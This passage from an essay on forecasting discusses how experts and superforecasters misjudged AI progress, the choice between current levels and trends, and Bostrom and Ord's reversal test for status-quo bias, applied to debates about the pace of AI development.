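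The largest misses were in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60% for AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI released a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

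Just before the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Metaculus forecast for when one would arrive was around 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many users don't update their forecasts, so the site's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Within a week of the announcement, the market price for someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the jump was an overreaction.

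Even so, Mayland's 2% for 2027 will probably count as a good forecast. His question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so a solution published in late 2026 cannot qualify until late 2028. The institute took seven years to recognise the one earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture. At that pace, the 2030 question would also resolve No, even though the proofs had appeared four years earlier.

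Some predictions about AI were too bold. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, a scenario they helped write in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. The figure was later revised to 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true. The failures include claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five hand-picked cases cannot establish a rate, but superforecasters had given the one success, the olympiad gold medal, a 2.3% chance.

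Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts or the public do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that early in 2026 their median forecast was that AI would beat them by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* judged that the best systems had probably matched them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024 and that people have had no chance to improve on them.

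### Today's level or the current trend

For an event such as a coup, "no change" means that it does not happen. For a quantity it could mean two things: that the number stays where it is, or that it keeps moving as it has been. Mayland's other forecast shows how far apart these can be. In late 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. If that level holds, the share in 2030 is still 0.27%. If the share had doubled over the previous year and then grows by the same number of percentage points each year, it reaches about 1.1%. If it goes on doubling, it reaches

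0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%,

which was Mayland's forecast. Each of the three assumes that something stays constant. Doubling cannot last, since another three years of it would take the share past 100%. Mayland expected the usual S-shaped curve for new technology, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off, and thought that driverless cars were just entering the steep part.

Todd made the second of these assumptions about benchmarks and later saw the mistake. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and the same amount of progress from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%. It is natural to treat the first rise as a two-point gain, but a forecaster who adds two points each time will be nearly right at first and later far too low.

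The 2022 tournament gives some support for using trends. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasters with two simple formulas, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. Their median forecast did slightly better than the no-change formula but no better than the trend. Both formulas benefited from the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly.

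Choosing a trend still takes judgment. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Past solutions were an even worse guide to the Millennium problems. Mayland noted that the seven problems had been around for about 100 years on average and that mathematicians had solved one. That is one solution in roughly 700 problem-years, which implies a slightly under 1% chance per year that any of the remaining six would be solved. This rate is based on the work of human mathematicians and doesn't account for how quickly AI was improving.

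For unemployment, today's level is a much better starting point, because the rate rises and falls without a lasting upward trend. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America. Most forecasters had expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by then, and Todd counts that among the predictions that held up. Particular groups could still be having trouble that doesn't show up in the national rate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), at Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The experts surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expect beginners' share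 of new hires at large technology companies to stay near its current low, and some think AI is a cause.

AI can improve quickly on benchmarks while unemployment stays steady if the economy adopts new abilities slowly. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. For example, a driverless car may be ready years before every city allows it on the road.

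## The reversal test: a check for status-quo bias

A forecasting record can show that someone expects too little change, but not that they value the present too highly, because no later event settles how good the alternatives would have been. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for such value judgments. Their main example is a safe, affordable genetic treatment that would make people more intelligent. They set aside rights and duties and considered only whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance.

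Many critics of enhancement thought that raising human intelligence would be bad. They argued that cleverer people might become bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons, and that inequality would grow if only the rich could pay. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead, by some equally safe method. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse.

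The reversal test applies to any quantity. Someone who thinks that both raising and lowering it would be bad overall has to explain why no change to it would be an improvement. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

The test rests on a geometric argument. Let *V*(*x*) be how good the consequences are when the quantity has the value *x*. If *V* is a smooth curve, it slopes up or down almost everywhere. Where it slopes up, a small increase is an improvement, and where it slopes down, a small decrease is. A small increase and a small decrease both make things worse only at a peak, and most curves have few peaks. Nobody chose the present average level of human intelligence for its consequences, so it would be a coincidence if that level were a peak.

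It is less of a coincidence for a quantity to be near a local optimum when people have been adjusting it. Bostrom and Ord note that their test may change fewer minds about economic policy than about human biology, and suggest that people may be less biased about policies because they have more practice thinking about them. Another possible explanation is that governments keep revising taxes and interest rates to improve them, so the current values have a fair chance of being near a local optimum.

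People can also prefer whatever level they already have. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose between six combinations of reliability and price. Some customers had a much more reliable supply than others. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. Some of this preference for the current service may be reasonable, since a household used to power cuts may already own a generator.

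The test is weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain a peak. This affects their criticism of the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried about substantially longer lives, did not want shorter ones, and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it needs to argue for that. But the council could consistently have welcomed five extra years of life while fearing a hundred.

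### Four possible answers

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways a critic of enhancement might answer the challenge. One is to argue that natural selection has already found the best value. They accept this for the ratio of heart size to body size, but not for intelligence. Modern life rewards abstract reasoning more than life on the savanna did. Large brains were once hard to feed and made birth dangerous, but plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced both problems. Selection may also have missed improvements that needed several mutations at once, and it favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they make people's lives better.

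A critic could instead object to the cost of changing. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, for example, but switching might cost more than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord reply that the costs of adapting to higher intelligence, such as new school curricula, would come once, while the benefits would be permanent. They accept the objection to making everyone four inches taller, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height and there is no obvious benefit to justify replacing them.

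Transition costs narrow the range of changes for which the test is useful. The benefit of a change shrinks as the change gets smaller, but some of its costs do not. For example, a country that moved its road signs one-tenth of the way to metric would still have to replace them all. The test works best for changes large enough to justify their transition costs but small enough that a peak is unlikely to lie between the status quo and the new value.

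The argument from risk is that we may not know which changes would be improvements. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses exceed the possible gains when both are weighted by their probabilities. A 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50 is worth taking because the average result is a gain of 4. If the possible loss is 200, the average result is a loss of 11. Bostrom and Ord add that greater intelligence could reduce other dangers, such as pandemics. They also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as clever as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music. The example shows that unforeseen benefits can be enormous, but not that they are more likely than unforeseen disasters.

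The last answer comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, creating cleverer people instead of other people benefits nobody. Bostrom and Ord point out that existing people could still gain from a more capable younger generation, which might cure their diseases and support them in old age. Existing adults could also take the treatment themselves. Almost everyone thinks it would be foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint, so they need a reason to think a small rise would not be good for them.

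### The Double Reversal Test

Weighing transition costs against permanent benefits relies on intuition, which may be biased. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised a longer version of the test, the Double Reversal Test. Suppose average intelligence is 100 on some scale. A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply, and it will cause brain damage that lowers the average to 95. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points. Most people would use it, and the average stays at 100.

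Years later, the poison is about to disappear. The brain damage will heal, and because the therapy is permanent, the average will rise to 105 if nobody does anything. People could hold it at 100 by pouring new poison into the water, but that would be absurd. Letting it rise has the same result as giving the therapy to a population that was never poisoned. Anyone who would use the therapy to offset the poison, and would later leave the water alone, therefore has a strong reason to favour enhancement now.

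In the story, "status quo" can mean either the current value of a quantity or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. A person who would use the therapy to preserve the current value, but would also leave the water alone and let events take their course, cannot be relying on either meaning consistently, so neither explains the judgment that 105 is acceptable.

Bostrom and Ord say that this judgment already takes account of evolution, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics. Their claim about risk depends on their assumption that the therapy is medically safe. With a real treatment, the poisoned population would have years of evidence about side effects by the time the water cleared, while a population considering it for the first time would have none. Someone could reasonably continue the therapy in the first population and refuse it in the second.

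### Reasonable attachment to the present

Bostrom and Ord define status-quo bias as an inappropriate or irrational preference for the existing state. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that preferring the existing state can be fully rational. If rationality depends only on a person's own desires, Nebel sees no plausible way to condemn the preference. If some things are worth wanting whatever a person desires, it may be right to give extra weight to valuable things that already exist. For example, someone who refuses to exchange an old friend for a slightly better one isn't necessarily making a mistake.

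Under this kind of conservatism, *V* peaks wherever people happen to be, because moving in either direction destroys something they have. This answers the simple test, but only where there is something valuable to lose. It gives no reason to preserve brain damage, so it doesn't conflict with the second half of the poison story.

In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends the bias itself, suggesting that innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord's replies about evolution apply here too. Caution that helped our ancestors survive may be badly suited to choices they never faced.

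Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord need to clarify the burden of proof, that they overlooked a way critics can meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believed. The size of the burden matters because many critics could give some reason for thinking the present value is good, but hardly any could prove that it is best, and supporters of change could rarely meet that standard either. Failing the test is grounds for suspecting status-quo bias, but the proposed change still needs its own arguments.

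Some opponents of enhancement pass the reversal test easily. The philosopher Michael Sandel objected to parents choosing their children's genes. As Bostrom and Ord read him, he also thought parents already had too much influence over their children, so he did not need to defend the current level of influence.

### The pace of AI progress

No published work seems to have applied the reversal test to the pace of AI progress, but it is a useful example. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes how people worried about human extinction commonly favoured not actively speeding AI up, but dismissed actively slowing it down. If they thought that either speeding up or slowing down would make things worse, they needed to explain why the existing pace was best. The test doesn't apply if they merely thought that slowing down was impossible, because it concerns whether a change would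 be good, not whether it is possible.

People who want AI development to go faster or slower than it does now both pass the reversal test. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mostly favours moving quickly until AI reaches general human-level ability, then pausing briefly before full deployment. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in that paper abhorrent. At most one of them can be right, and the test can't show which.

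Bostrom's paper does not use the reversal test, but it contains the kind of calculation that could answer one. In an early version of the model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, an annual death rate *m*₀ of 2.5%. A successful launch of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would extend that to 1,400 years, a death rate *m*₁ of about 0.07%. A failed launch would kill everyone. If safety research reduces the risk of failure at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

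(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives roughly 19%. At that point, waiting another year would remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2% of people would lose the long life that a launch would have given them. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is about nine years. At 20% it is eight months, and at 10% it is zero.

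The best date varies so much with these inputs that the date the world is heading for would match it only by luck. The result also depends heavily on whose interests count. The model covers only people alive now, and Bostrom warns in a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the model omits factors needed to decide which timing is best overall. One is the loss of all future generations if humanity dies out, which could justify a far longer wait.

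Defending today's pace by appealing to risk requires showing that the risks of slowing down and speeding up balance at that pace. It isn't enough that a slowdown could hand the lead to a reckless developer and a speed-up could outrun safety research, though both dangers may be real. Competition largely sets the present pace, rather than concern for the world as a whole. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company could therefore be right that slowing down alone would be harmful, but wrong to conclude that it would be harmful for everyone to slow down.

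Someone can object to a method of slowing progress without objecting to slower progress itself. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret military projects, enforcement might require oppressive surveillance, or computing power might accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended. Someone who opposes a pause for these reasons could still be glad if progress slowed because chips became harder to make. Asking about such an accidental slowdown separates the two objections, much as Bostrom and Ord set aside medical risk by assuming that their treatment was safe.

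"The pace of AI" is also probably not one quantity. Bostrom, for example, wants general human-level AI to be ready soon but released only after some delay. Companies could also speed up safety research while slowing the training of larger models. Someone who rejects both "faster" and "slower" may want some parts to go faster and others slower, in which case the test should be repeated for each part. A yes-or-no proposal, such as a permanent ban on superintelligence, may have no opposite change to ask about.

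### Two meanings of the status quo in AI disputes

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). They were concerned that AI systems doing AI research could make progress much faster.

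In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares AI to a car travelling at 65 miles an hour. Pausing means braking, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car to 10,000. Mowshowitz adds that most of the statement's signatories want AI to go at least as fast as the opponents do, because the speed the opponents consider "fast" is well short of the rocket's.

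The signatories are defending the status quo if it means the current speed of AI progress, but they are asking to change it if it means whatever happens without intervention and progress is already accelerating. Each side can therefore accuse the other of proposing something radical. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, assumes that the default is changing and that acceleration may at some point be so high that the world needs to pace it. An opponent who expects progress to continue at roughly its present speed will see no purpose in a restriction. Part of the dispute is about this forecast, so agreeing about values would not settle it.

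The car also shows why the reversal test has little force against someone who opposes both the brakes and the rocket. Those changes are so large that a person can reject both just by believing that the best speed is somewhere between 0 and 10,000, without thinking it is 65. A sharper test is to ask whether 60 or 70 would be better.

People can also use uncertainty about the default as an excuse for leaving it alone. One topic listed in the summary of the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Carrying on is also a choice with uncertain consequences, and in the rocket case it would not keep things as they are.

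### Checks that suit forecasts

The reversal test cannot correct a forecast, because things often persist without being optimal. Someone can think the United States should adopt the metric system and still give it a 1% chance of doing so by 2030. Habit, the cost of switching and political deadlock can all keep a bad arrangement in place.

Asking the question in its negated form is a check that does suit forecasts, because wording can greatly change people's answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman that Bostrom and Ord describe, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 of them, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble, but 22% did when the same programme was described as letting 400 die. The participants were making choices, not estimating probabilities, but the results are a good reason to test whether forecasts also depend on wording.

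For Anna's 5% forecast, the negated question is how likely the two countries are to get through December without an invasion, and her answer should be 95%. If she answers both questions in one sitting, she will probably subtract her first answer from 100%, so it is better to ask them some weeks apart, provided there has been no relevant news and the deadline is still distant. In a group, half can answer each version. If one half gives an average of 12% for invasion and the other gives 80% for no invasion, the total is 92%, and the 8-point shortfall is due to the wording or a difference between the halves.

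A total of 100% shows only that the answers are consistent. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal would have passed the test by giving a 97.7% chance that it wouldn't win one.

The other check is to vary the deadline. An event with a 10% chance each year has a

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

chance of happening within five years. Suppose Anna gives an event 10% for the next year but only 15% for the next five. Her answers imply that if the first year passes quietly, the risk drops to about 1.4% a year. That could be right if everything depends on an election this spring. If she has no such reason, at least one of her answers is wrong, and she may have been thinking "probably not" both times without considering the extra four years.

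The yearly chance does not have to be constant, and with AI it often won't be. Mayland gives a 2% chance of a recognised AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. If it hasn't happened already, that implies a chance of about 15% a year between 2027 and 2030, and about 10% a year in the following decade. This fall can make sense, because a problem still without a recognised AI solution in 2030 would probably be one of the harder cases, or have a solution held up by a slow committee review.
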